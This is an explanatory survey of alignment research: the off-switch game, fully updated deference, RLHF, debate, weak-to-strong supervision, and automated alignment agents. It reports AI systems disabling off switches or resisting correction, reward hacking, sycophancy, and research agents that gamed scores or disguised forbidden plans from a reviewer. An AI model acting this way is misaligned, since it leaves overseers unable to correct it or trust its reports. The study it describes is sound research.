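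Yudkowsky and Soares answer this argument in their book. They accept that researchers can experiment on weak systems, but argue that a method that works before an AI is able to take over must also work afterwards, when the AI has options that researchers could not safely give it in a test. They don't think AI assistance solves this problem, because an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust.

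The shutdown problem supports each side in part. An agent with the indifference correction would pass any test of whether it stopped when someone pressed the button. Its faults would appear only once it could build other machines or interfere with the button, which is the kind of gap that worries Yudkowsky. But Soares and colleagues found those faults on paper, before anyone had built such an agent, so people can learn at least some of what they need in advance. Christiano seems right that the need to succeed first time does not by itself make success hopeless. No one yet knows how much weak systems reveal about much stronger ones, and the book's confident claim that everyone would die depends on their revealing too little.

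The two men had also disagreed about how abruptly AI would improve, and had made predictions about it that others could check. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. This counts slightly in Yudkowsky's favour, but a single event is weak evidence for choosing between forecasts of 8% and 16%.

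### Who continues the mathematics

Much of the mathematical work now happens outside MIRI. Iliad, an organisation that runs conferences on alignment theory, scheduled a five-day meeting on agent foundations for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. The planned topics included logical induction and decision theory. Iliad's larger conference, ILIAD, first met in 2024, and the organisers announced a third, with 150 to 200 places, for August 2026 in Berkeley. A new group called AIXI Labs plans to study AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, and to develop safety measures from the theory.

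Researchers also still use the shutdown problem as a starting point. Nayebi (2026) restated the five requirements of 2015 in a workshop paper in January. That year Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, started the Corrigibility Research Fund, which he manages as an unpaid volunteer at another non-profit, Lightcone Infrastructure. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) he promised at least $200,000 for the year, about half in grants and half in prizes for finished work. He welcomed theory, but warned that he was unlikely to fund work too esoteric to interest people who make decisions about real systems, or work incompatible with current machine learning. These conditions would probably have excluded MIRI's private project of 2017, which sought an alternative to gradient descent.

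More than 100 people and teams applied in the first round, asking for about $2.5 million. Harms made eight grants totaling $132,000, as he reported in *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*. Most of the projects involve experiments with language models. The largest grant, $35,000, went to Ian Kahn, who is building a test of how corrigibly models behave and will try to train a model with corrigibility as its only goal. Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu received $20,000 to spend eight weeks formally defining corrigibility and trying to prove that it leads to properties such as willingness to shut down. They plan to check the proofs by computer. Harms wrote that he was unsure they could make progress.

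## Can a machine be safer for being unsure what people want?

MIRI's researchers tried to add a shutdown button to an agent that already had a fixed goal. Stuart Russell thinks the fixed goal is the mistake. In August 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley with a group of academics that included the roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. Its objective, as Russell (2023) put it in *Progress Report*, is to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". In his book *Human Compatible* he proposed three principles for such systems:

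1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The program that rode the bicycle in circles treated its reward function as the definition of success. A machine built on Russell's principles would instead treat all human actions, including writing a reward function or reaching for the off switch, as evidence about a goal it cannot observe.

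### Learning by watching, and by being taught

Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses an actor's behaviour to infer the reward function it is pursuing. Russell proposed IRL in 1998 and developed algorithms for it with Andrew Ng. Abbeel used related methods to teach a helicopter aerobatics from an expert pilot's flying.

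Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two flaws keep IRL from solving value alignment by itself. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning may learn to want coffee for itself, when it should get coffee for her. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of getting the person what she wants. The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person acts as efficiently as she would if the robot weren't there, but she could teach it better by slowing down, explaining the steps and showing it where she keeps the spare beans.

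Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled alignment as a game between a human and a robot. At the start, a parameter θ, which describes what the human values, is drawn at random. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the probability distribution it was drawn from. At each step, they both observe the state of the world s, choose actions a_H (human) and a_R (robot), and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Because they share the reward, the robot gains by learning what the human values, and she gains by teaching it. Researchers now usually call such games assistance games.

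In an example from the paper, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49, and the robot initially considers every split between the two equally likely. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples, probably by a wide margin, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

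Games with two players and hidden information are usually very hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this kind is easier, because the robot needs to remember only the current state and its current beliefs about θ. Even so, they could solve only tiny examples.

### A written reward as evidence

Engineers usually write down a reward or train a system on one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) examines what a robot should conclude from that reward. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on land with only dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. Her reward function doesn't mention lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive into the lava.

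Their method assumes that Alice chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the places she had in mind. If w̃ is the reward she wrote, w* the one she really meant and M̃ the training environment, then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × the true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃),

where a higher β means a more reliable designer. The robot uses this to work backwards from w̃ to w*. A reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it would have produced identical behaviour on Alice's test land, so her choice tells the robot nothing about lava. It does tell the robot a good deal about grass. The robot then picks the route that does best under the worst reward function it still considers plausible, which takes it round the lava.

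In simulations on small grid maps, with lava covering 5% of the test land, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and had to work from raw sensor readings. It did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that labelled every patch of ground as one of the familiar types.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that such a robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold, and hoped it would eventually ask Alice about them. They also warned that the method requires the robot to consider some possibility close to the true reward, a condition that matters for the whole programme.

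### The off-switch game

CHAI's best-known argument concerns a robot that can disable its own off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which the robot is considering an action and has three options. It can bypass human oversight and act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

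Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, and she knows what she wants and chooses accordingly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot waits because it can learn from her decision whether the action is good for her.

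People make mistakes, though. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Waiting is better than going ahead only when e is below 0.4. A switch thrown at random, say by lightning, corresponds to e = 0.5 and makes waiting worth 1, so the robot would protect itself from lightning. If the action is good with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, going ahead is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. Waiting is better exactly when e < 1 − p, so the robot defers only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is.

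| Probability that the action is good | Go ahead | Wait for a human who never errs | Waiting is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | never better |

In the last row, the robot has no incentive to defer because it is certain what the human wants. It gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect judge, and loses by waiting for anyone else. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the human first communicates her preferences. If she is only partly rational, the robot must have some uncertainty or it will disable the switch.

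A constant error rate keeps the arithmetic simple, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a human who errs less often when more is at stake, which helps their case. They also recognised that deference is sometimes wrong. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. Designers also cannot just make the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be too hesitant to be useful, and the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from.

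This improves on the correction that MIRI's researchers had studied, which at best left an agent indifferent to its shutdown button. Here the robot has a positive reason to leave its off switch working. But that reason depends on the robot being unsure in the right way about what people want, and the main objections all concern what happens when it isn't.

### When the doubts are the wrong ones

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which MIRI supported, examines how a bug could affect a robot that is unsure what people want. In one example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so that the robot computes 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot is still unsure about θ, but this no longer makes it safer. Whatever θ is, the robot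 rates the risky action above both the safe one and shutting down, so it ignores the order to stop. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which is an average loss of 2.5 over all cases. She can never gain more than 2, so she would do better without the robot.

Carey then gave the robot a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe action, shut the robot down if it disobeys, and expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The benefit disappears if the faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey still thought verifying one small shutdown module was more realistic than getting the robot's whole model of human values right. The off-switch theorems assume that nothing relevant has gone wrong, so they leave out the situations in which people would press the switch.

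Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed this kind of error as future work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda co-written by Andrew Critch of CHAI, accepts Carey's point that a system whose uncertainty is badly specified may still resist correction. An engineer could combine the two approaches by giving an uncertain robot a hard-wired switch as well.

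Yudkowsky's objection, the problem of "fully updated deference", would apply even to bug-free code. The robot defers because people know something it doesn't. If it can learn that another way, it no longer has a reason to defer. Suppose the human is wrong 10% of the time, so that waiting is worth 5. The robot could instead disable its switch, lose half a point studying her, learn for certain whether the action is good, and then act or not, which would be worth 5.5 overall. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that other sources of information might give the robot a reason to disable its switch.

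If the robot's model is right, she should welcome the extra half point. The danger is a robot whose studies lead it to the wrong answer, like the agent in MIRI's corrigibility paper that learns which drug works best and still resists anyone who tries to stop it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a comic version in which an AI is sure that people want a universe full of paperclips, asks only for their favourite colour and then kills everyone.

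Russell replied to Alexander that this AI is absolutely certain of something absurd, which could happen only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every other human goal. He added that "keep observing" is an action too, and that an uncertain AI has reason to ask permission for it unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless. He also rejected the complaint that learning values merely moves the problem up a level, arguing by analogy that writing a correct algorithm for square roots is real progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number.

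Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but he thought nobody knew a rule that would produce anything close to them. An AI stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. If it foresees that point, it has reason to protect itself now.

Russell and Yudkowsky were partly answering different questions. Russell argued that if the AI's final idea of human preferences were slightly wrong, but acting on it still gave people 99.9% of the possible value, they would be far better off than on their own. That may be so, but the AI would still not let them correct the remaining 0.1%, which was Yudkowsky's concern. Yudkowsky seems right that uncertainty is no substitute for an off switch that works when the designers have made a serious mistake. Russell is right that Yudkowsky's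 objection implies disaster only if the mistake is serious, and the objection by itself doesn't show that it would be.

### Can behaviour reveal preferences at all?

A theorem gives some reason to expect a machine to make mistakes about what people want. Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every week. He may want money and misjudge the odds, he may understand the odds and enjoy the draw, or he may want to lose money and be acting rationally. Even a complete record of his purchases would fit all three explanations.

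Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with some planner, such as one that produces the same behaviour whatever R is. So even predicting her every action would not be enough for a machine to infer what she wanted. Whatever the machine did on her behalf, its loss would be at least half the worst possible under some reward function it couldn't rule out.

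Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when faced with such ambiguity, fails here. One of the simplest accounts is that she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, mistakes included. A sensible account is longer because it also has to describe her biases. And for any sensible account, there is another of nearly equal length in which she wants the opposite of everything and always chooses the worst way to get it. The two reversals cancel out, so both accounts predict the same behaviour. These results about simplicity are less rigorous than the first result, since they depend on which programming language is used to measure length.

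Armstrong and Mindermann did not conclude that the task was hopeless. People constantly judge one another to be irrational, and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what human mistakes look like. Engineers could build these assumptions into a machine. Asking the man what he wants helps only if the machine makes another assumption of this kind, that he knows what he wants and is telling the truth. Russell's third principle is incomplete because behaviour is evidence about people's preferences only when combined with a theory of how they fail to act on them.

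CHAI is better placed than most AI groups to look for one because its faculty includes the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths. He has worked on the idea that many biases are sensible ways to use limited time and brainpower. Armstrong and Mindermann thought it extremely difficult to turn this into a working method.

A robot that only watches a person cannot always learn her goal, even if she is perfectly rational. If every good first step towards the kitchen is also a good first step towards the garden, for example, the robot cannot become sure that she is going to the kitchen. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a general version of this and links it to robots that resist correction. In its remedy, which builds on the paperclip lesson, the human chooses actions that reveal her goal and the robot interprets them as hints.

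### The centre's work now, and language models

CHAI now covers much more than assistance games. The *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) invited about 250 people and asked for posters on 15 topics, including interpretability, formal verification, AI governance and AI ethics. Assistance games and human–AI collaboration were listed together as one topic. CHAI's *Our People* page lists Ben Plaut, who studies how models handle unfamiliar inputs; Michael Cohen, who works on how long-term planning agents might escape human control and how to regulate them; and Jonathan Stray, who designs recommender systems for news. Emma Pierson, a faculty member, studies inequality and healthcare, which are closer to the ethics community's interests.

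Former members have taken the centre's ideas elsewhere. Adam Gleave, who did his doctorate there, founded the research organisation FAR AI. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who was first author on the papers about assistance games, reward design and the off switch, became a professor at MIT.

For years the main practical complaint about assistance games was that they worked only in toy settings. *AssistanceZero* (2025), whose authors include Russell and Dragan, applied them to building houses in the video game Minecraft, where the assistant had to work out which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the player had in mind. It extended AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, with a neural network that predicts the person's actions and the reward. In a study with human players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. This is good evidence that the method can handle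 a vast number of possible goals, though a Minecraft house is much easier to define than what makes a person's life good. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preferences to change from round to round. It also proves fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if those changes may depend on earlier events in the game.

Language model training has so far adopted only part of the programme. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs, also treats human choices as evidence about a hidden reward. But RLHF usually then maximises the learned reward as if it were the true one, whereas the off-switch argument requires a machine that remains uncertain while it acts. CHAI's *Our Research* page still describes current AI as built on "maximizing some proxy for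 value", and *AssistanceZero* presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF. No leading developer is known to train its main models by solving such games.

One obstacle, as Alexander pointed out in his post, is that nobody knows how to build uncertainty about human values into a network trained by gradient descent. Russell answered that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that engineers can program directly. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar approach for assistants based on language models. It represents the user's possible intentions in plain language and has the assistant weigh what it would learn from a question against the effort the user would need to answer it. The assistant uses its own imperfect model of the user, which deliberately differs from the simulated users in the tests.

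## What do the alignment teams inside AI companies aim to do?

The alignment teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic study the language models that their employers build and sell. They try to make today's models behave as intended, and to find methods that will still work when models are more capable than the people supervising them. Much of their agenda dates from June 2016, six months after OpenAI was founded and before Anthropic existed.

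Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. Public discussion had concentrated on superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought the case for safety research did not need such extreme scenarios, which could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They wanted ordinary machine-learning researchers to take up the subject, so they chose five problems on which people could already run experiments. They illustrated each one with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

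- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking, another name for specification gaming: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess by disabling its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and it can't ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
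- Distributional shift: the robot learns habits in an office that are dangerous on a factory floor.

A designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many other breakable things to penalise each one separately. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising every change to the room instead, but noted that the robot would then try to stop other people from changing anything. The designer could penalise only differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. They presented these ideas as starting points and also proposed experiments.

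*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defines an accident in terms of what the designer intended, which leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of that paper's problems to real cases and found the vocabulary useful but too narrow, because failures also depend on the people and institutions around a system.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

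Few people could write a reward function for a good backflip, but most can recognise one. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind built on this in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the paper behind most later work on RLHF. A person cannot score everything an agent does, because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the person's judgements. The procedure repeats four steps:

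1. The agent acts, more or less at random to begin with, and the software cuts short clips from its behaviour.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. The training procedure adjusts the reward model so that its scores predict the person's choices better.
4. The agent learns to earn high scores from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. As *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains, the method assumes that the probability of preferring a clip depends exponentially on its total reward. If the reward model gives clips a and b the totals r_a and r_b, then

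P(a preferred to b) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b)).

If the reward model gives clips a and b equal totals, the predicted probability that a person picks a is 50%. If a is 1 point ahead, the probability is 2.718/3.718, or about 73%, and a 3-point lead gives about 95%. Training adjusts the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. When a is 1 point ahead, the correction is about 2.7 times as strong if the person picks b as it is if she picks a. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 points to both clips changes nothing. The reward model can therefore learn which clip is better, but not whether either is good.

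Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without having to define a backflip, using about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time. But the same research produced the simulated robot that fooled its evaluator by only seeming to grasp an object.

In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in work known as InstructGPT. Contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings to score answers, and used reinforcement learning to raise the model's scores. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released that November, in nearly the same way.

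Anthropic published a variant called Constitutional AI in December 2022. Developers write a list of principles, the constitution. The model drafts an answer to a harmful request, criticises the draft against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model judges which of two answers better fits the principles. These judgements replace human comparisons for harmlessness in training the reward model, while people still supply the comparisons for helpfulness. A constitution is easier to inspect than thousands of separate judgements. The company still decides what goes into it, though in a later experiment it asked the public to help.

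### Answers that people can't check

RLHF trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, which are not always good answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the flattery.

Users could see the flattery, but a rater may miss a serious flaw in a very long program written by a model, and training then rewards flaws that raters miss. The teams therefore don't expect RLHF to be enough for systems much more capable than people. Amodei and colleagues raised the problem of scalable oversight in 2016 because asking people for feedback is expensive. Researchers now use the term mainly for the harder case, in which people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one without help.

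One way to help people judge AI systems' answers is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed at OpenAI in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories the judges were not allowed to read. Human judges answered 88% correctly after a debate and 60% without help. This is encouraging, but these judges lacked only information, which the debaters could supply by quoting the story. That put them in a better position than a judge who cannot follow the argument.

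Another approach is interpretability, research into what a network computes internally, which might reveal deception or hidden goals that its answers don't. Chris Olah's team at Anthropic reported in May 2024 that it had found millions of patterns of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, many of which matched recognisable concepts. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, which showed that the pattern influenced its behaviour. Showing that a model has no hidden goals would be much harder. In 2025 an interpretability team at DeepMind gave the technique for finding these patterns lower priority, after finding that a much simpler method was better at detecting harmful requests.

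### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Its goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that July. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and run it on a large scale.

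Its best-known experiment, which it published that December, addressed the problem that people will one day supervise systems more capable than they are. Nobody can test this directly yet, so the team made a weak model, at the level of GPT-2, supervise a strong one, GPT-4. The weak model labelled examples, often wrongly, and the team trained GPT-4 on those labels. It then measured

performance gap recovered = (strong model taught by weak − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model).

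For example, suppose the weak model scores 60% and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half the gap. If it only copied the weak model's mistakes, it would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

GPT-4 did better than its teacher, GPT-2. When the team also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on a range of language tasks. The results were much worse for predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, which is the task most like RLHF. The team also said the analogy is imperfect, because a superhuman model that has read so much human writing might imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitates GPT-2's.

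The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team, moving its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised.

Leike joined Anthropic the same month. He had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021, so he has worked on alignment at all three companies. Amodei and Olah had gone from Google to OpenAI, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had helped write *Concrete Problems*, spent about six months at Anthropic before joining a newer company, Thinking Machines. Christiano left for the non-profit sector and later government, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. The teams share many methods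 partly because the same people developed them at one company after another.

### Claude as an alignment researcher

Work on the Superalignment team's plan also continued at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents, which proposed ideas, ran experiments, tried again, and did better than human researchers. Leike was an author, as was Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had worked on the original experiment at OpenAI. Wen and colleagues argued that alignment research has more promising ideas than people to test them. When Anthropic presented the work in April, in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it noted that its models already help to develop their successors and asked whether they could also speed up alignment.

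That August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested the approach on ten known faults, including deception, flattery (sycophancy), social bias, privacy violations and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on a small open model and read one another's results. Each test was limited to about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

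Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closed. A method that raised the model's score on a test from 60% to 80% had closed half the gap. The researchers combined the results of three to five tests for each fault using a geometric mean, which multiplies the results and then takes a root. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on the third, its ordinary average would be 60%, but its geometric mean would be zero. The agents therefore could not succeed by neglecting one of the tests.

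The design included several other precautions:

- The agents never saw the questions in the tests.
- An extra test remained hidden from them altogether.
- A second AI system read their code, and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model.
- Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

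On all ten faults, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always in Petri, an automated audit that converses with a model to provoke bad behaviour. But the gains were uneven. In sycophancy runs used as a comparison for stripped-down versions of the system, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

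Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each on a method. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, passing it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%. But the people had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison. The result is better evidence that trying many ideas cheaply works than that Claude has better ideas. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

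More surprisingly, 30 new runs that Chen and colleagues started from the human research ideas did no better than runs in which the agents chose where to begin. An experienced researcher's advice apparently added little on problems with a clear score and a large literature.

Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a test in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that an agent that tried harder could cause worse problems.

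In a final trial, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. The corrected model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the released model, after training on only about 2,400 examples. This is the closest the study came to the Superalignment team's plan, in which people use the AI they have to align the next one. But Sonnet was working to raise the model's score on the same kind of audit that then measured its success, whereas in the main experiments Petri was an independent test.

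All of this depends on having a way to measure the fault. Chen and colleagues chose faults with existing tests partly because automation is riskier on problems where flawed human judgement would let an AI's errors pass, a concern that critics outside the company have developed further. They don't claim that their results extend to such problems, which include scalable oversight itself. Anthropic's blog gave the work a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's own title is more accurate because it includes "well-characterized" and omits "reliably". Using several agents at once may also have a drawback, since Anthropic reported in another study that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

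### Asking for time

In 2026, staff at these companies began to argue publicly that alignment research needed more time. On 28 July they published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all at companies building frontier models, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 five days later. The signatories included Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

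The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary, though they did not ask for an immediate one.

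By September Amodei thought it was necessary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company during a test in July. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believed that researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

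1. Each company gives independent evaluators lasting access like that of its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind expressed support. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown.

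Amodei (2026) set out Anthropic's aims more fully on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the company exists to reduce the risk from the whole industry's AI, not only its own. It tries to do this through a "Race to the Top", in which it publishes safety methods and adopts good practices that rivals copy to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He admitted that the strategy works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. He still opposed a complete halt, but said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible.

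Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the company was using the time to improve alignment and protect its models from theft. It had transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow. After training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wanted a law that would impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading company and let the authorities block the training or release of models that fall short of safety standards.

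OpenAI published its own statement within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which could be raised as safety methods and human abilities improve. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became too intelligent. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future.

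They suggested setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements in reasoning. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have improved. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* pointed out that the proposal relies on agreement between companies and doesn't say who would check compliance, whereas Amodei's relies on law.

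Google DeepMind described its technical approach in an April 2025 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues. They want to align models by using AI to help people judge them, and to monitor and restrict the models in case that fails. They concentrate on misalignment and deliberate misuse, and say less about mistakes and about harms from many people and systems interacting.

### Safety work or product work?

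Critics often accuse these teams of improving products and calling it safety. RLHF is the obvious example, since it turned a model that merely continued text into an assistant that people would pay for. Christiano answered in 2023 that RLHF was the simplest method likely to work at all, that researchers needed to try it before they could study harder problems, and that someone would soon have developed it anyway. The first two points are convincing, but the third is hard to test and does not show that the work was good for safety on balance.

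In a 2024 paper, Richard Ren and colleagues used "safetywashing" more precisely, to mean progress in capability presented as progress in safety. They gave many models a general capability score based on standard tests, then checked how closely it correlated with the models' results on safety tests. The correlation was high for several popular safety tests, including one of truthfulness, so a company could do better on them just by building a more capable model. The results differed on other tests. For instance, more capable models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge because they knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

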